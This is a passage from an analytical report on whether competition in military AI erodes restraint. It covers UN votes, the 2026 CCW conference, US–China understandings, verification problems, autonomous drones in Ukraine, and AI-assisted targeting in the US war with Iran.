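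A secret limit can't reassure rivals, however, so for claim 2, that states accept no common limits, it is almost as bad as no limit. Openness also biases the evidence. The United States provides most of the documented cases of weakened safeguards partly because its officials publish strategies and its judges publish those officials' emails.

### The race as an argument against rules

Officials and companies can also use a race to oppose rules they dislike for other reasons. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a state must give up safety oversight to win. He gives several American examples. In 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That year, supporters of a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual American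 states argued that the country would lose the race to China without the ban, but Congress did not enact it.

Abiri thinks the argument persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Charles Ess suspected much the same of Silicon Valley in 2020. But a convenient argument can still be correct, so Abiri supposes the race is real and gives three reasons why deregulation would not help to win it.

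His first argument is that a lead in AI doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so he thinks a country would be giving up permanent safety for a temporary advantage. This is a good objection to hopes of lasting dominance, but it is less persuasive to a general who fears a crisis next year, when a lead of a few months might matter. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes teams less careful.

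His second reason is that good regulation often speeds up innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty. He notes that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. This is plausible for companies that need their customers' trust. It applies less to armies, which don't have to win over buyers, although soldiers also need to trust a weapon before using it.

Abiri's third reason is that deregulation makes the country that deregulates less safe, because it makes disinformation and biological weapons easier to produce and later encourages the release of systems that nobody can control. This is the strongest of the reasons, because these dangers would hurt a state even if it won the race.

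The usual reply is that unilateral restraint gives the other side an advantage. Vice-President JD Vance made a version of this argument in Paris in 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian governments were already using AI to strengthen their armed forces. The extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the argument some support, since a safety minimum that applied only to the leader made a disaster more likely in the model. Abiri's evidence about innovation does not answer the argument in cases where a safeguard slows the side that adopts it.

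But the reply applies only to limits that a rival could exploit. Of the two limits that Anthropic defended, the ban on lethal autonomous warfare could put the United States at a disadvantage if China used autonomous weapons well, though a much smaller one if Amodei was right that Claude was too unreliable for the job. The other, a ban on the mass surveillance of Americans, would give China's army little or no advantage, so the need to compete with China is a poor reason to lift it.

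## United Nations votes and talks on shared limits

A limit puts a state at less of a disadvantage when its rivals accept it too. Claim 2 is that the five states accept no such shared limits. They have had to take public positions on the question at the United Nations, where the General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions every autumn. Each of the 193 member states has one vote. Drafts go to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly, and the resolutions are non-binding recommendations.

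### How the five states voted

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It took up military AI as a whole in 2024, after several smaller groups of states had discussed it outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In 2025 it also took up AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. The table gives the final votes in the full Assembly.

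| Subject and year | Yes–no–abstained | United States | China | Russia | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152–4–11 | Yes | Abstained | No | Abstained | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166–3–15 | Yes | Abstained | No | No | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | No | Abstained | No | No | Abstained |
| Military AI, 2024 | 159–2–5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Abstained |
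| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | No | Yes | No | No | Abstained |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 | No | Yes or abstained | No | No | Yes or abstained |

The vote totals for autonomous weapons come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and its records of the same name for 2024 and 2025. Those for military AI in 2024 come from the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024). For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists every state that voted no. It also lists abstentions on autonomous weapons and military AI, but not on the nuclear text. China is on neither list for military AI and was voting that day, so it must have voted yes.

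The five states have never all supported the same text. In 2024 the United States opposed Russia and North Korea on both subjects, and in 2025 it voted with them on all three.

This supports claim 2, but less than it seems to, because none of the resolutions would have stopped anyone from building a weapon, and China could vote for talks without limiting what it bought. The 2025 resolution on military AI arranged informal talks in Geneva. The one on autonomous weapons asked a group of experts to finish drafting possible elements of an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations".

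A no vote is ambiguous too. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the delegate said that the resolution on autonomous weapons pursued a goal Russia could not accept. Russia has long wanted to keep the subject in a smaller forum where it has a veto. But it does support some UN texts on AI. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, passed a Russian draft on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. North Korea was a co-sponsor. The draft calls for protecting human rights throughout an AI system's life but leaves out military uses.

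Support for rules on autonomous weapons has continued elsewhere. The First Committee's resolution of autumn 2026 won 163 votes, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The group's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reported 156 votes in the same committee a year earlier. The 2025 text lists "an emerging arms race" among the dangers of these weapons, so most governments have formally endorsed at least the worry behind the arms-race argument.

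### Why the United States changed its vote

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the 2024 resolution on military AI, which grew out of two international summits, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain*. The next year's version went a little further by scheduling a three-day meeting and asking UN officials to summarise it. The bigger change was that Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as US president.

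The American delegation told the committee in its *Explanation of vote* that the administration would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI". It said the resolution risked leading to a global regime with central control over the technology and American soldiers, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It also called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI, citing the Pentagon's early policy on autonomous weapons.

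The statement does not mention a rival. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) links the vote to Trump's call for victory in a race for "global dominance" in AI and to technology executives' complaints about international controls. The link is plausible, but an administration that dislikes the UN in general might have voted the same way without a race. In the same statement, the delegation complained about references to gender and to the UN's development goals in a report on cybersecurity.

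Few governments followed. Israel and Burundi also changed their votes on military AI from yes to no, and Argentina changed from yes to abstaining, but the number of states in favour rose from 159 to 167.

The delegation did say that it welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN. Three months later, in February 2026, Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series that the Netherlands and South Korea had started. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed a non-binding declaration of principles. Neither the United States nor China signed, so the American objection was not only to the UN as a forum. Both had endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and the United States, but not China, had endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024.

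The summit also produced some evidence for claim 3, that competition makes states give up restraint. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who was well placed to know what other ministers were saying, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to be bound by limits that their adversaries could ignore. The Netherlands signed the declaration anyway, as did Ukraine, which had especially strong reason to fear falling behind a rival. However, the declaration was easy to sign because it imposed no binding duties.

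### The nuclear vote and the line between democracies and autocracies

In the 2025 nuclear resolution, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated their nuclear weapons. Nine states voted against it: the United States, Russia, North Korea, Britain, France, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and Israel.

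Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to what the Assembly demanded. Their opposition therefore does not show that they want a machine to launch their missiles. They probably objected to the Assembly making any demands about their arsenals, particularly in a text that looks forward to abolishing them. The demand also covers whole communications networks, and a state can automate parts of those while leaving the decision to fire to humans.

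Human control would not remove the danger. Klare reports experts' warnings that false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems that leaders rely on. If a president personally approved a launch after seeing a false image of incoming missiles, the decision would still be under human control as most governments use the term.

This vote gives little support to writers who contrast responsible democracies with unrestrained autocracies, since five of the nine states that voted no are democracies. Possession of nuclear weapons predicts the result much better. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no, compared with three of the other 184 UN members. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, also describes a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

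The votes on autonomous weapons only partly support the democratic theory. In 2024 the only three states to vote no were Russia, Belarus and North Korea. But the 15 that abstained included Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine, India and Israel, all democracies, and most of them close to Russia or at war with it. The United States voted yes in 2024 and no in 2025. It was a democracy both times, so its system of government can't explain the change.

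Fear of a neighbour may explain the abstentions better than form of government does. By 2025, however, Poland was the only one of the six eastern European states still abstaining, although Russia was no less threatening. The 2025 text may have been easier to support because it sent the work back to the smaller forum that Russia and several other military powers prefer.

Landmines provide a clearer example of the effect of fear. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. These democracies gave up an ethical limit they had kept for years because a dangerous rival did not share it, which is almost exactly what supporters of claim 3 describe. Their decision also suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons without Russia might not last among the countries on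 its borders, even if it began with wide support.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Russia's preferred forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years.

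In September 2026 the convention's group of experts agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The members still had to decide whether to start those talks at their review conference, from 16 to 21 November.

The most detailed account of the conference is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold plainly wanted a treaty, but the significance of the wording changes he records is clear without his interpretation.

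Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, disrupting the conference. Once the conference got under way, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish negotiations within a year. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

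By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Another would have had the protocol mainly clarify existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". On Friday afternoon a draft called for a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed able to explain the term.

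The states that wanted a treaty then gave way in stages overnight. They first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, which would be presumed to become a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. Under the draft at around two in the morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were out of the text. The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

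The Russian delegation reportedly insisted that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. According to Jurist, it made the legal argument that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. These positions differ in principle, since a government could think the law incomplete and still want only voluntary rules to fill the gaps, but in Geneva both worked against a treaty.

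The group of experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only at the end whether it should bind them. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". He is right to a small extent, because the experts' earlier task was to draft elements for an instrument and they now have to draft the instrument itself. But Russia and the United States can each veto the result, and neither gave any sign of wanting it to be binding.

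Løvold concludes that governments serious about the problem will have to negotiate outside the convention. Governments negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster bombs this way, but Russia, China and the United States joined neither. Such a treaty could still make the weapons disreputable or harder to buy, but it would not be a shared limit among the states said to be racing.

### China's and Iran's positions

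Løvold and Jurist both blame Russia and the United States for the outcome and do not name China among the states that held it up. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which sounds stricter than anything Washington has offered. What the ban would cover depends on a definition that China set out in a paper for the talks that year. A weapon counts only if it has five features:

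- it is lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it attacks regardless of conditions, situations or targets
- it learns from its surroundings and can develop beyond what humans expect

A drone that finds and attacks trucks along a road without human approval is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. China's definition, which has five conditions, excludes the drone if its operator can recall it or if its software stays the same during the flight. A weapon that met all five conditions would endanger the army that launched it, so few commanders would want one, and China would give up almost nothing by banning it.

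In 2018 China also proposed to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development. It has since distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have the five features, from "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control and which states may regulate. The second category contains nearly everything armies are trying to build. This helps explain China's abstentions on autonomous weapons. It can present itself as a supporter of a ban without accepting the wider limits that most other governments want, and it does not have to block a treaty itself while Russia and the United States are doing so.

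Iran's position is less clear. It belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that has called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, yet it has abstained in the Assembly every year. Neither Iran nor North Korea is a member of the CCW, so they can't veto a protocol, but one would not bind them unless they chose to join. Members also decide for themselves which protocols to accept. Even an ideal protocol from Geneva could therefore have placed no limit on Iran, North Korea or any of the other three states that declined it.

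### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts, in nearly the same words. This is the best counterexample to the absolute form of claim 2, because two of the five states publicly accepted the same limit.

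The limit is narrow. Neither leader probably wanted a computer to make that decision, and the statement does not cover warning systems, conventional weapons or AI advice to a president. It also did not lead the next US administration to support the Assembly's nuclear resolution. Still, many arms control agreements began by ruling out things that neither side wanted to do, and officials can build on a promise of this kind.

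The Trump administration rejects UN rules but has been willing to talk to China directly. After the two countries' leaders met in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel addresses the risk of accidental war but does not restrict what either country builds. If an AI system from one country breaks into the other's military network without orders, a quick and credible explanation could prevent retaliation.

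Crisis calls help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused. Chinese officials have often withdrawn such contact when relations are bad, which is when it would be most useful.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released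 after the talks mentioned this agreement.

If Bessent's account is right, this limit would be much wider than the one from Lima. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or only that an officer chose the area where a drone searches for targets on its own. Negotiators of a written agreement at least have to settle on the same words in both languages, even if those words are often vague. An oral agreement that only one side has described doesn't commit the other side to anything, and it gives a lieutenant designing a drone unit no reason to do anything differently.

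### Why verification is hard

Even with a clear written limit, each state would be unsure whether the other was complying. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a safety minimum helps only if somebody enforces it, which requires knowing who has broken it.

The Cold War missile treaties worked partly because missiles are large. The first, in 1972, limited launchers that satellites could count, and later treaties let inspectors visit bases. A state that wanted to cheat had to dig silos or build submarines, which took years and left traces.

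Inspectors can't tell from the outside whether a drone needs human approval to attack, so they would have to examine its software. Suppose a state owns 10,000 drones and has secretly given 1% of them software that lets them attack without approval. Inspectors who examined 100 drones picked at random would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one with the forbidden software. But if the state installed the software only after the inspectors had left, they would have no chance of finding it. A state could not evade a limit on missiles this way, because silos take much longer to build.

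Few armed forces would allow the inspection, because a rival that examined the software to see whether a drone waits for human approval would also learn how it recognises a tank and perhaps how to fool it. The software also might not settle the question, because a drone that asks for approval in peacetime may have a different setting for when the enemy jams its radio.

One partial solution is for a weapon to keep a sealed record of who approved each attack, which investigators could read after a suspected violation, though a state at war is unlikely to hand over such records. Governments could also limit things that outsiders can see, such as the number or range of armed drones, without restricting their software. A rival could check compliance with these limits, but they would not address much of what worries campaigners.

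Treaties without inspections can also work when states have little use for the weapon, as with blinding lasers, which the CCW banned in 1995 before any army had used them widely. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for almost two decades. Armed forces are already much keener on autonomous drones than they were on blinding lasers.

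## AI in weapons and targeting in recent wars

Armies want autonomous drones largely because radio links fail. In Ukraine both sides jam the frequencies that pilots use to steer small attack drones, and a drone that loses its pilot in the last few hundred metres usually misses. Onboard software can finish the flight without the pilot. Recent wars provide a better test of claim 3, that competition makes states give up restraint, than policy documents do, because they show where armed forces have taken decisions away from people and what pressure they were under at the time.

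Wreckage is usually the best evidence, since outsiders can photograph a chip and ask its manufacturer about it, although the side that holds the wreckage chooses what to show. Official statements are most believable when they embarrass the government that makes them. Journalists' anonymous sources may be well informed but still have something to hide. Weapons makers' descriptions of their own products deserve the least trust, because they are partly advertising.

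### How a drone keeps to a target without its pilot

The simplest system is a tracker. The pilot flies the drone by video, sees a truck and marks it on the screen, and the onboard computer stores that patch of the image. In each new frame, the computer searches near the truck's last position for the closest match and steers the drone to bring that match back to the centre of the picture. It also updates the stored patch as the truck's image grows and changes shape. Once the pilot has marked the truck, the drone can follow it without a signal from the pilot, so jamming the radio no longer protects the truck.

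A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames a second gives its computer 600 chances to correct course. The first corrections are the hardest because the target looks smallest from far away. If the picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a seven-metre truck is about 9 pixels wide at 500 metres and about 43 at 100 metres. Smoke, a tree or a similar truck nearby can make the tracker lose its target or switch to the wrong one.

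A person chooses the target for a tracker, but a detector can find one that nobody has pointed out. It is a neural network that has learned from labelled pictures what objects such as trucks or fuel tanks look like. The person may choose only the area, and a line of code determines whether the drone waits for approval. Until recently, the two armies used machine vision on a large scale only for tracking, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

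### The Zaporizhzhia drones

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026).

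Ukrainian investigators gave several reasons for thinking no pilot was involved. The Molniyas they took apart had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none was transmitting. The wrecks contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is made by the American company Nvidia. Its unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain, which a drone can compare with the ground below to stay on course, and code specifying what kinds of object to attack.

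Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, which is strong evidence because the admission was against the company's interest. The other claims depend on Ukrainian officials, who read the code. Meduza points out that the photographs show two other drones, not the one that killed people. The evidence that Russia is using this type of weapon is therefore stronger than the evidence that one caused any particular explosion.

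The drone was only partly autonomous. A person chose the petrol station before launch, and the software was meant to choose the exact point to hit, such as a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone then failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. They died because the drone flew badly, not because it mistook them for a target. A pilot might have steered round the building or called off the attack. But people had set the policy of attacking petrol stations. BlackSeaNews' *Мини-компьютер Nvidia обнаружили в самонаводящихся российских дронах* notes that Russia had already made them one of its main targets.

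The same computer has turned up in other Russian weapons. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported one in the new S-71 cruise missile and said it "may indicate" the use of AI. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reported that the agency's public database contained nine Nvidia entries in November, covering seven types of drone and missile. The entries list kinds of component and do not show how many weapons carry them. A computer that can run a detector may also be running only a tracker.

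### Jamming and the responses to it

Russia developed the Molniya as part of a longer contest over the radio link between drones and their pilots. By 2023 jammers were stopping many piloted drones near the front. In spring 2024 Russia began using drones that trail a hair-thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed, and Ukraine soon built its own. Both sides also fitted trackers to their drones. In May 2026 Russia began testing the self-targeting Molniya over Zaporizhzhia. On 3 July, three days before the deaths, the Ukrainian news site DSnews reported that Russia was using the drone there in large numbers.

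A drone that flies without a radio link to a pilot avoids both jamming and detection by defenders who scan for that link. Defenders have to find it by radar, sight or sound and shoot it down. Ukraine increasingly does this with interceptor drones, some of which also use AI. Interceptor drones account for nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with an obvious interest in good results. In August, Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia had begun fitting some long-range drones with a sensor that homes in on air-defence radars.

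This is the best battlefield evidence for claim 3. Russia reduced human control in large part because its enemy was jamming its drones. Optical fibre was another possible response, since it resists jamming and keeps a pilot in control. But the cable limits how far a drone can fly, and each drone needs its own pilot, so cost matters too. For example, if a drone costs $1,000 and jamming leaves it a 20% chance of hitting, each hit costs $5,000. If a $300 computer raises the chance to 50%, the cost of a hit falls to $2,600, and an army short of money or pilots will want the computer even if it has no interest in autonomy.

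Ukraine is under the same pressure. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a test two years earlier in which drones attacked anything they found in a set area. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, said the ten drones had no connection to an operator. He said crews who later flew other drones over the site, near Bakhmut, found that the test drones had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. If he is right, Ukraine gave up more human control than Russia did in Zaporizhzhia, and did it earlier. But his account is the only evidence, and he works in the industry that makes such weapons.

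UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Either the rule has an exception for tests or Ukraine isn't following it. Germany is paying for 50,000 Ukrainian attack drones. *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* (Chiu, 2026) describes their software as autonomous targeting software, a term that can cover anything from software that tracks a target to software that detects targets and needs no human approval.

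Some drone builders doubt that full autonomy works well enough. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer quoted in Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This limits the use of autonomy in practice, but the limit will weaken as the software improves.

### Designs and parts shared between states

Few of these weapons come from one country alone. Russia first fired Iranian Shahed-136 drones at Ukraine in September 2022. They fly to coordinates that a crew enters before launch, so the basic model needs neither a pilot nor AI. In October, American officials said that Iranian trainers were in Crimea to help Russian crews. Iran also sold Russia the design, and a factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, now builds the drone as the Geran-2.

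Russia has since developed the design well beyond the original. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found the radar-homing sensor on Geran-2s and a Chinese camera in the jet-powered Geran-4. Ukrainian authorities say about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider. The Nvidia computer in the S-71 missile dates from March 2025, three years after the company stopped selling directly to Russia. Nvidia says resellers supply these computers widely and it can't track each one.

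North Korea has gained experience and perhaps technology. From late 2024 it sent more than 10,000 soldiers to Russia's Kursk region, a deployment both governments later confirmed. The soldiers first learned about drones by suffering heavy losses to them. In June 2025 Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said Russia had agreed to help North Korea make Shahed-type drones at home. This is Ukraine's claim about the plans of an enemy and a closed country, so it deserves much less weight than physical evidence such as wreckage or the confirmed troop deployment.

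Russia, Iran and North Korea therefore look more like a bloc than three separate competitors. This matters for the arms race argument because Iran did not arm Russia in response to Russian AI, and North Korea can acquire in months what it might have taken years to invent. Their cooperation also complicates shared limits, since a state that accepted a limit could still sell parts to a state that hadn't.

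But the bloc is only loosely aligned. Russia did not fight for Iran when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. China's role is largely commercial, and Ukraine depends on Chinese drone parts too. Enemies also copy each other's designs. In December 2025 the US military announced that it had sent a squadron of cheap attack drones modelled on Iran's Shahed to the Middle East.

### Maven and the war with Iran

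The main American system, the Maven Smart System, helps people choose targets. It began as Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage from the Middle East because there was more than analysts could watch. The software company Palantir turned the project into a decision-support system that more than 100,000 people now use, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

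*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven works. The software combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other reports into one map of the battlefield. Users can ask for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. For each target, the software suggests which unit is best placed to attack, from what direction and with what weapon. An officer reviews the proposal and approves it on the same screen. After the strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

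The United States used AI on a very large scale after attacking Iran together with Israel on 28 February 2026. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or over 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said in March that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". His statement is reasonable evidence that the military used these tools, but not that they made its decisions smarter.

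Accounts of what language models did are less consistent. The military had added Anthropic's Claude to Maven in late 2024 and was still using it when the war began, although the Pentagon had just broken with the company. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both accounts might be loose descriptions of the same work. It is well established that the military used a language model in planning, but not how much the model contributed to any particular strike.

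Maven's accuracy is also uncertain. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon figures from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. These figures are two years older than the war, and recognising objects is only one part of choosing a target.

### The school in Minab

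On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so accounts of the causes come from officials who spoke to journalists.

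The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed its bright walls and football pitch. An American analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some of Cooper's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. These details come from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, summarising American reporting from September. CCTV has reasons to publicise American failures, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also describes the analyst's missed record and the unconnected systems.

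In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part. By September, officials were listing overreliance on AI among the causes. The two accounts are compatible, since people entered the bad data and failed to correct it, and some were less careful because they assumed the software was checking.

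This differs from the automation bias that Horowitz and Kahn tested, because the staff relied on the machine for a check it was not designed to make. Requiring human approval would not have helped, because a reviewer looking at the same outdated records would have had little reason to object.

Speed increases the harm from such mistakes. Lawfare argues that bad data leads to bad results, and that AI produces them at a new speed and scale. Suppose planners working by hand approve 100 targets a day and get 2% wrong, or two a day. Software that halves the error rate but lets them approve 400 targets a day results in four mistakes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that the time officers have to check whether a target is military is "exceedingly small". By that account, the United States formally kept human control but reduced it in practice to gain speed.

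The case supports the idea that armed forces trade care for speed in war, which is narrower than the arms race argument. The pressure to be fast did not come from competition with another state's AI, since Iran had no comparable targeting system. People also made similar errors under pressure long before Maven. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

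Shabibi (2026) studied the early use of Maven in Somalia in *Maven's dawn* and found that civilian harm rose after the software was introduced, with no evidence that the software reduced it. This is evidence against the claim that AI makes bombing more precise, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the project began.

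In September a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran, including at the school (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the US military has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI for this makes some sense, because software could be good at comparing old satellite pictures with new ones. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

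### Chinese and North Korean weapons

China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so there is no comparable wartime evidence of how it uses AI. The best substitute is evidence of what its military, the PLA, buys. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University counted 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. Reuters reported in October 2025 that PLA tenders had asked for robot dogs that scout in packs. It also reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used the Chinese language model DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. China also displayed uncrewed aircraft, uncrewed submarines and ground robots at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025.

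Tenders and contracts show what an army wants and what it has ordered, while a parade shows only that a vehicle, or sometimes just its shell, exists. Russia displayed its Uran-9 robot tank in Red Square in May 2018, and within weeks a Russian military institute disclosed that the tank had repeatedly lost contact with its operators in Syria. The Chinese records are good evidence that the PLA is serious about autonomy, but they can't show whether its machines would work under jamming or whether officers would let them attack without approval.

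There is even less public evidence about North Korea. State media said in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones with AI, and published photographs of explosions, which can't show whether a pilot steered the drones to their targets. The government also wants its enemies to think its weapons are advanced. A modest version of the claim is still plausible, because target trackers run on cheap computers and North Korea has a partner that already uses them. But no public evidence shows that its drones can choose targets in combat.

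### Whether AI caused either war

AI has made both wars more intense, by letting more drones reach their targets in Ukraine and by helping American planners find far more to bomb in Iran. But neither war is a good example of Claim 4, that competition in AI makes war more likely to begin. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 to control it, before autonomous drones mattered, and the US government's public case against Iran rested mainly on Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. No government is known to have attacked because a rival was pulling ahead in AI.

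AI could have contributed to the Iran war less directly, by leading Trump to expect a quick victory and making him more willing to start the war. Feldstein thinks that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and that the course of the war surprised them. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces. Whether AI influenced Trump's decision in this way in February 2026 depends on what his advisers told him beforehand, and those records are not public.

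## Leaked and official documents on AI policing in China

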